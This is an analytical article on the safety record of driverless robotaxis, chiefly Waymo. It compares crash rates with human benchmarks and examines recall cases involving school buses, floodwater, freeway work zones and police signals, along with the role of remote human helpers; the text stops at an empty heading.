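At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. That rate covers all American roads and counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives data for a closer comparison. On roads other than freeways in four of Waymo's urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, counting a crash between two cars twice. At that rate, a human-driven fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

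At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. On 19 January 2025, a six-car pileup in San Francisco killed a man and his dog. According to The Frisc, it is unclear whether the Waymo was at fault, and the crash is missing from Waymo's reports to the state. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and drove off. Police were looking for that driver, according to Boing Boing (2025), and Particle News reported at the time that nobody had yet determined liability. The federal record in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* shows whether a vehicle was involved in a crash, but not whether it was at fault.

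OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, mentions a fatal collision without giving a date or place, so it could be one of these two or a third.

With two fatal crashes, the 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes both three and six. The record therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

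Both fatal crashes meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes. In the figures for human drivers, roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are more likely to be fatal, especially as another driver struck the motorcyclist in Tempe. But the difference is a reason not to use the 95% reduction in serious crashes to estimate the effect on deaths.

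### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that Waymo ran the analysis itself. The company replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the mileage and crash lists, including earlier versions. A better answer comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports on several companies' cars, read the descriptions, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 relevant crashes, 22% met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

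The study is a preprint, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective. It is also not wholly independent, because the mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo, and two of the researchers worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies. But the researchers used a different human benchmark and method of dealing with unreported crashes, and still found a large reduction.

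The two sources report similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, partly because two differences between them cancel out. The human injury crash rate that Waymo uses is about 2.5 times the IIHS rate, but Waymo also counts about 2.4 times as many injury crashes per mile for its own cars. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, between its own count for its cars and the IIHS rate for human drivers, Waymo's rate is 55% lower, although the years and the mix of cities don't match.

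**The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.** Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Its simulations do compare its system with an attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe". To match Waymo's injury rate, attentive drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the human average. That would be a demanding standard, though the crash data can't rule out that they meet it.

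**Waymo may drive on easier roads.** Weighting by location answers part of this objection, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the area used for comparison. IIHS compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with human drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland, and found a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes. IIHS put the human injury rate for that region at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 even before the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's choice of area is probably fairer, because dense city streets are riskier.

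Crash rates also vary by time of day and are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because its human mileage figures are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Nobody can turn these shares into crash rates without mileage for each kind of road, but the difference in speed limits suggests that the two groups drive on different mixes of streets.

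**Driverless cars sometimes crash with nobody inside to injure, which may lower their injury rate.** Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people aboard. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes. Applying that increase to Waymo's latest figures reduces its advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 75%. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside the car and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. Its reduction in crashes that open airbags is also 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

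**The record leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes without any contact.** Police data don't include vehicles that weren't touched, so Waymo excludes its own untouched vehicles from the comparison. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison omits this crash because nobody touched its car and because it happened on a freeway. Waymo points out that it does count crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo. The exclusion also applies to human drivers, but it favours whichever group obstructs traffic more often, and stopping in the wrong place is one of Waymo's typical mistakes.

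### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Nobody can make the same comparison for any other company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American operators must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Before Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, it had 41 driverless crashes that a human driver would probably have reported. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These percentages don't show which fleet crashed more often per mile.

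Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But the company redacts nearly all the important details from its reports, including what happened. If human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's benchmark, then less than a million driverless miles without an injury crash would show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles, so the main obstacle is disclosure. To run the test, outsiders would need driverless mileage by month and location, separate from supervised driving. The same test for serious injuries takes about 18 million miles. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

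Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver aboard. May Mobility reported two. In one of those two, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Neither company provides the mileage needed to calculate injury-crash rates.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. That would be enough for a useful comparison, but the Chinese government doesn't release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about crashes and other problems. The lack of reported crashes in China therefore doesn't show whether the cars are safe.

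### What crash rates leave out

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anything. In June 2026 CNN published an analysis of hundreds of robotaxi incidents, drawn from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos (SFist, 2026). CNN's later summary, carried by Scripps News, lists robotaxis that allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes, ignored emergency closures and came within inches of pedestrians crossing lawfully. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful.

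CNN's collection proves that such failures happen, but it doesn't show how often. Five hundred incidents over 250 million miles would be one per half a million miles, but nobody knows how many more went unrecorded. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, because bystanders rarely film them running red lights. Cities could improve the data by logging incidents consistently. Austin already has a public dashboard, though its count depends on who complains. It listed 31 incidents in 2026 by mid-May, including two failures to stop for a school bus, according to the Dallas Observer (2026).

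A low crash rate can also hide a consistent failure in a rare situation. Waymo argues that its rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. That is a good argument for situations the fleet meets regularly, but it is weaker for rare ones. Suppose a hazard comes up once in ten million miles and the cars mishandle it every time. Over 271 million miles, they would fail about 27 times. If one of those failures caused a serious injury, Waymo would have four serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction in such crashes would fall from 95% to 93%.

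Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times before a recall in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. These incidents don't affect the hub's results, which cover only surface streets. In November, after three Waymos entered another work zone without hitting anyone, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. The regulator acted on a pattern of conduct without waiting for enough crashes to show it statistically.

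An average per mile is also a poor measure of failures that affect many cars at once. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that many Waymos stopped and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco, after the traffic lights and mobile networks went down. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. If one fault could cause dozens of crashes on the same day, the Poisson intervals would badly underestimate the uncertainty. A fleet may drive hundreds of millions of miles before such a day occurs.

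## Failures on the road and what happened after the repairs

Crash rates show how often a fleet does harm, but not why a particular car did the wrong thing. Accident investigations and recall notices sometimes give the cause, which determines whether more training data would have helped. If the data contained nothing like the situation, the obvious remedy is to collect examples of it. If the data contained similar situations and the car misread this one, developers need examples that distinguish it from whatever the car mistook it for. If the car recognised the situation but gave priority to another aim, more examples of the same situation may not help. Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data, so they usually have to infer the cause from what the car had registered before it failed.

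Recall notices are the main source of information on Waymo's recent failures. Recalled driverless cars rarely go to a workshop. American law requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA and the public about any safety defect, even one it has already repaired. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 over low-speed collisions with chains and gates, months after updating their software, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The manufacturer writes the notice, so the stated cause is its own diagnosis and may be incomplete.

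### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

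The car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away. By the braking formula in UN Regulation No. 157, a car at that speed needs about 39 metres to stop. The software used the remaining time as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
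| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Staying still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Staying still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software's design did not account for people crossing a road outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using its record of where she had been, so it never established that something was moving steadily across the road. That would have been enough to predict a collision without identifying the object.

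Uber's engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that the car wouldn't brake hard at false alarms, and this delay took up most of the time that was left. They had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking as well. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

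Recordings of people crossing roads away from crossings would have done little to prevent the Tempe crash while the software's design did not account for such pedestrians. These recordings would have been easy to get, since people cross this way every day. The delay was a different kind of fault, because the design put avoiding false alarms ahead of responding to a danger that the software had already recognised.

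Uber later ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through a revised version of its software. That version identified a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay fairly tests whether the engineers had fixed the faults the NTSB described, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle pedestrians in other unusual places, because the engineers knew the scene when they made the repair.

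### A collision that the car misread

The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 already had rules for what to do after a collision. Depending on the kind of impact, it would either stay where it was or pull over to clear the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for the report Cruise released in January 2024.

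Exponent found that the car hit the woman with its front but registered a side impact, so it pulled over. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car reached nearly 8 miles per hour and stopped only when it detected a problem with the motion of its wheels. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

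Cruise's engineers had foreseen collisions in general, but the car followed a rule that would have been sensible in a different kind of collision. More examples of ordinary side and frontal impacts might not have helped, because a person under the car is nearly out of view of its outward-facing sensors.

In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove Waymo's 271 million miles would have about three to 27 such collisions, while a developer with a few million miles of testing would probably see none. Cruise changed the software to keep the car still in such cases. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so nobody found out how well the repair worked on the road.

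### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Koopman gives a flooded road as an example of a scene far outside ordinary training data, but Waymo reports in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The road had a 40-mile-per-hour limit, and Waymo defines the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

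Waymo had considered floods, since its generated test scenes include a flooded cul-de-sac. But its design seems to have lacked the right decision for a fast road when the car suspects, but isn't certain, that it can't get through. The notice doesn't explain why the car continued. The car may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface, or its software may have treated stopping as the greater risk. Stopping in a fast lane is risky, given how often other drivers run into the back of Waymos. The wording of the notice slightly favours the second explanation, because Waymo attributes the defect to how the car responds to water it has detected.

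On the same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the notice on 6 May. The restrictions apparently did not cover every flood. Later that month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

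### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report from Atlanta about a driverless Waymo and a stopped school bus. The car had come out of a side street on the bus's right and crossed in front of it, near children who were getting off. It then turned left and drove down the other side of the bus, past the extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

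Austin's school district was regularly finding Waymo's cars passing school buses illegally. By 20 November, the cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week during the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

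Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to make room. The features had existed for some time but caused this behaviour only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September, and Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September.

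On this account, the cars recognised the stopped school bus but wrongly predicted what it would do next. They then gave more weight to keeping out of its way than to the requirement to stay stopped. More recordings of stopped buses would not obviously have corrected either error, since the cars were already stopping for them.

The fault also shows how an update can undermine the evidence from earlier miles. The engineers had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, and the unwanted effect appeared in a feature they had not changed.

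Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that making room for other vehicles no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The company said the updated cars were better than human drivers at this. In December it also held a session in Austin to collect data with real school buses.

In its recall notice, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. But by 1 December it had received 20 citations in Austin alone, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, so at least eight of those were not among the 12. They may have been issued before the faulty release or after the repair, or had a different cause.

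### A wrong answer from a human helper

More violations followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first is the best documented, and its cause was different from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. A school bus had stopped on a road with two through-lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

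The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant answered. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

A car that had learned to move when the vehicles around it moved would probably have left with one of the first four. This one stayed until it received the answer, which is evidence against that shortcut, at least in this scene. There is also no sign that it moved to make room for the bus, so the November repair may have been working as intended. The car's hypothesis about what was in front of it was correct, but its confidence was too low for it to act, and the human who was supposed to settle the question answered incorrectly.

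Several causes can produce the same dangerous act, and a repair may remove only one of them. A car may pass a stopped school bus because the bus is hard to see from a side street, the car is trying to get out of its way, or a person misreads the bus's lights on a screen. Engineers can truthfully report that they fixed one cause while the school district keeps recording violations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the December recall had not fully addressed the issue. The NTSB later began investigating another violation in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

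### Counting violations without counting buses

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's finding about when the incidents happened and Waymo's reply can both be true.

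Let k be the number of stopped buses that the cars met after the repair, divided by the number they met before it. Let r be the chance of a violation per bus after the repair, divided by the chance before it. A perfect repair would make r equal to 0, and a useless one would leave it at 1. The share of all violations that come after the repair is then:

kr / (1 + kr)

Most violations will come after the repair whenever r is greater than 1/k, where r is the risk per bus encounter after the repair divided by the risk before it, and k is the same ratio for the number of encounters. If the cars met as many buses after the repair as before it, a majority of later violations means that the repair or something else raised the risk. If they met ten times as many, the repair could have removed almost 90% of the risk per encounter and most violations would still have come after it.

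Mileage gives a rough estimate of k. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 135 million miles by the time of the repair and drove about as many again by the end of June 2026, so k is probably above 1 even if NHTSA counted incidents from the fleet's whole history. If it counted only from mid-September 2025, when the faulty release spread through the fleet, k is probably above 7, because the cars drove less than 20 million miles in the nine weeks between then and the repair. The majority that NHTSA reports could therefore have followed a repair that did almost nothing or one that removed about 85% of the risk. Publicity may also have inflated the later count, since schools and reporters had started looking for violations by then.

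The violations after the update show that it did not fix the whole problem. A single violation would be enough to show this, but estimating how much of the risk remains requires knowing the number of encounters.

Waymo's reply is stronger evidence of improvement than it may sound. Austin's schools were in session for roughly 20 weeks between the start of April and early November. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo could have expected about 30 citations. If it received none in those 20 weeks, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate. This holds only if people looked for and reported violations as diligently as before. According to Education Week (2026), the Austin and Atlanta districts report violations to the local police, who issue the citations, so a violation that no camera or bus driver records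 produces no citation.

Together, the two statements suggest that the November 2025 update left much of the problem in place, that violations continued through the winter, and that later changes to the software or to remote assistance reduced them. If so, Waymo's later work helped, but the company was wrong to describe the problem as solved in December. NHTSA hasn't confirmed this sequence. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency's query is meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

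A comparison with human drivers lacks the same number. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and Education Week notes that some of the videos show human drivers passing buses alongside the Waymos. But a count of human violators doesn't show how often people break the law without a count of the drivers who stopped. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that the cars behaved better there, had fewer school buses on their routes, or were recorded less.

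NHTSA asked for the right figure at the outset, when its December 2025 letter required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That figure has not appeared in public accounts of the query, and the total number of incidents is not public either, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The figure would settle the question quickly, because stopped school buses are common. As with the child who runs into the road, about 30,000 encounters without a failure would show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. If each of the 2,895 cars met one stopped bus every school day, the fleet would reach 30,000 encounters in about two weeks. Waymo may well have done this calculation privately, since its cars record what they pass.

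### Freeway work zones

The second failure to return after a repair involved closed lanes and roadworks on freeways. Waymo had opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The incidents that it has since reported to NHTSA fall into a few clusters:

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Reviewed it on 20 April, with the five below |
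| 19 April | 5 | The same | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the cars' operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered another work zone marked with cones | Added further limits, then stopped freeway service nationwide |

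In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the spring incidents to its cars "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo reports only that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It gives both causes for the seven cars in the Bay Area, without specifying which applied to each car.

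These are different faults and need different fixes. A car that doesn't recognise a line of cones as a closure needs more or better examples of cones, but if it recognises the closure and enters it to get away from merging traffic, its ranking of dangers has to change. The ranking may have gone wrong because traffic squeezes together and brakes where a lane closes, while the lane behind the cones is empty. Software that mainly measures the distance to other vehicles would rate the empty lane as the safest place on the road.

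One passenger's account is consistent with this, though it can't confirm it. Elliot Slade told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that he was travelling to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when the lanes began to merge and cars were moving in all directions. He remembers construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up.

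The cars seem to have kept their basic driving skills in these incidents. They steered between cones and continued at speed, and Waymo reports no collisions for the eleven autumn incidents. One would expect this from a car that competently followed the wrong priority or from one that mistook the closed lane for an open one, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between Waymo's two causes. It is also unclear from the notice whether engineers set the faulty priority by hand or the network learned it from data. Only a learned priority would be a proxy goal in the sense used here.

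The June update addressed both causes. Waymo improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in work zones, changed how it identifies planned closures, and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Making all six changes together was a sensible way to reduce risk quickly, but it means that later successes or failures don't show which changes mattered.

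Waymo began to return its cars to freeways on 25 June and expanded its service in California over the summer. By October its cars were entering closed lanes again. Eight failed to recognize lanes closed off with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November. Three days later, three of its cars drove into roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame.

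The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were holding back freeway traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The officers were running what Californians call a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because the officer swerving ahead of him with lights flashing obviously didn't want him to pass.

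Of Waymo's failures in 2026, this one looks most like the result of a situation that was rare or absent in the training data. It also illustrates Ed Olson's complaint about collecting edge cases, since a human driver can handle such a situation without having seen an example. But police lights and slow vehicles are both common, and the car only had to respond correctly to the two together.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions for what happened in May, according to CBS News. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed lanes that covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars. By the end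 of the month it had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

The number of incidents is again hard to interpret. Eleven cars in six weeks could be eleven failures in a thousand closed lanes or in a hundred thousand. The fleet and its freeway network had both grown since the spring, so a lower failure rate could have produced a similar count. The 13 incidents in April and May also happened on only three dates, so they may reflect three or four situations that the software could not handle, each encountered by several cars. Checking this would require Waymo to report how many of its other cars passed the same closures correctly.

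California imposed its ban without a failure rate, but one would help it decide when to let the cars back. The department has said it will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A count of closures that the cars handled correctly, with safety drivers on board, would be much better evidence of that than a few months without incident.

### An officer's signal

Waymo filed another recall for its whole fleet on 19 November, over a failure to remember police instructions. On 8 May 2026, one of its cars approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from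 behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep an officer's instruction in force once it could no longer see the officer.

The car's software had therefore recognised a familiar situation and interpreted it correctly. The officer's signal then stopped influencing the car while it was still needed, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that another aim outweighed it. Uber's software had a related weakness in 2018, when it discarded Herzberg's previous positions each time it changed her classification. A training set can contain thousands of officers and thousands of passing lorries but few sequences in which a lorry hides an officer for long enough to matter, and counting the officers would not reveal that gap.

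This is the only crash that Waymo has connected with the fault. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the repair as complete. A few weeks without another such crash are no evidence that the repair works, because the old software had also gone months at a time without one.

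A test track can easily reproduce the situation with one person in uniform and a few large vehicles. The tests would have to vary how long the vehicles block the view, because software that follows an instruction for only ten seconds would pass every test with a single lorry but could still pull out in front of a long convoy.

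## What operating limits and remote helpers contribute

When Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and closed lanes, the company first responded by restricting where they could go. A fleet's safety record therefore reflects operating limits, maps, hand-written rules and human helpers as well as its trained model. The more these contribute, the less the record shows about training coverage.

### Limits, maps and fixed rules

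Operating limits can improve a record without any change in the model. Suppose a car fails once per million miles on most roads and 50 times per million on flood-prone ones, where it drives 2% of its miles. Its overall rate is about two per million. Keeping it off the flood-prone roads halves that rate, although it handles water no better than before. Waymo applied limits of this kind to all 3,791 cars in its flood recall, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*

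The public benefits from operating limits as much as from a better model. But a clean record within those limits is not evidence of how the car would drive outside them, and the limits help only with hazards that someone can locate in advance.

A detailed map can show a stop sign that a lorry is hiding, so the model has less to work out from its sensors. Maps help most with permanent features and least with roadworks or a spilled load, unless staff learn of the change and update the map.

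Hand-written rules can constrain whatever path the model proposes. Mobileye published a well-known set in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap of:

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The rule is based on the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can (B) while the car accelerates at its maximum (a) until it responds, then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum (b). If both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the gap must be at least 40 metres.

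The safe-distance rule needs no training examples, so it works even behind a type of vehicle absent from the model's training data, provided the car measures that vehicle's distance and speed correctly. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 59 metres, and a car that still uses 4 in its calculation will follow too closely. The rule also covers only distance, not what objects on the road mean, so a car can satisfy it while driving down an empty lane closed off by cones.

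When the software can't find a safe way forward, it can stop the car in the safest place it can reach, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that if no remote helper answers, a lorry would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Some stops are much less safe. After a "system malfunction" stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, some passengers were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

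### How a car asks for help

Markey had questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. The replies from Motional and Waymo give the most detail about how a request works:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual traffic control at a pick-up point. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl. Waymo's may send a request even when the software could proceed confidently.
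2. The car sends a question or a proposed plan, along with a view of its surroundings.
3. At Waymo, software assigns the request to a free helper with certification for that type of task.
4. The helper answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
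6. The helper moves on to the next request. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car.

Motional can also turn the helpers' plans into training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that the software learned to handle them, although the share could also have fallen because other kinds of requests grew.

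All seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They disclosed more about signal delay and remote control:

| Company | One-way signal delay | Can a helper drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from American centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, a tool Waymo had used only in training |
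| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |

The time a person needs to understand the scene matters more than these delays, which Markey's office treats as a serious risk. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about a metre during the extra 100 milliseconds of delay when Waymo's helpers are abroad, and 56 metres while a person thinks for five seconds. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

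Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in the Philippines. There was about one helper for every 43 cars, or 11 seconds of helper time per mile. If each request takes 30 seconds, the helpers could be handling one every three miles driven or sitting idle most of the time, so the staffing figure shows little about how much the cars depend on them.

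### Koopman's four conditions

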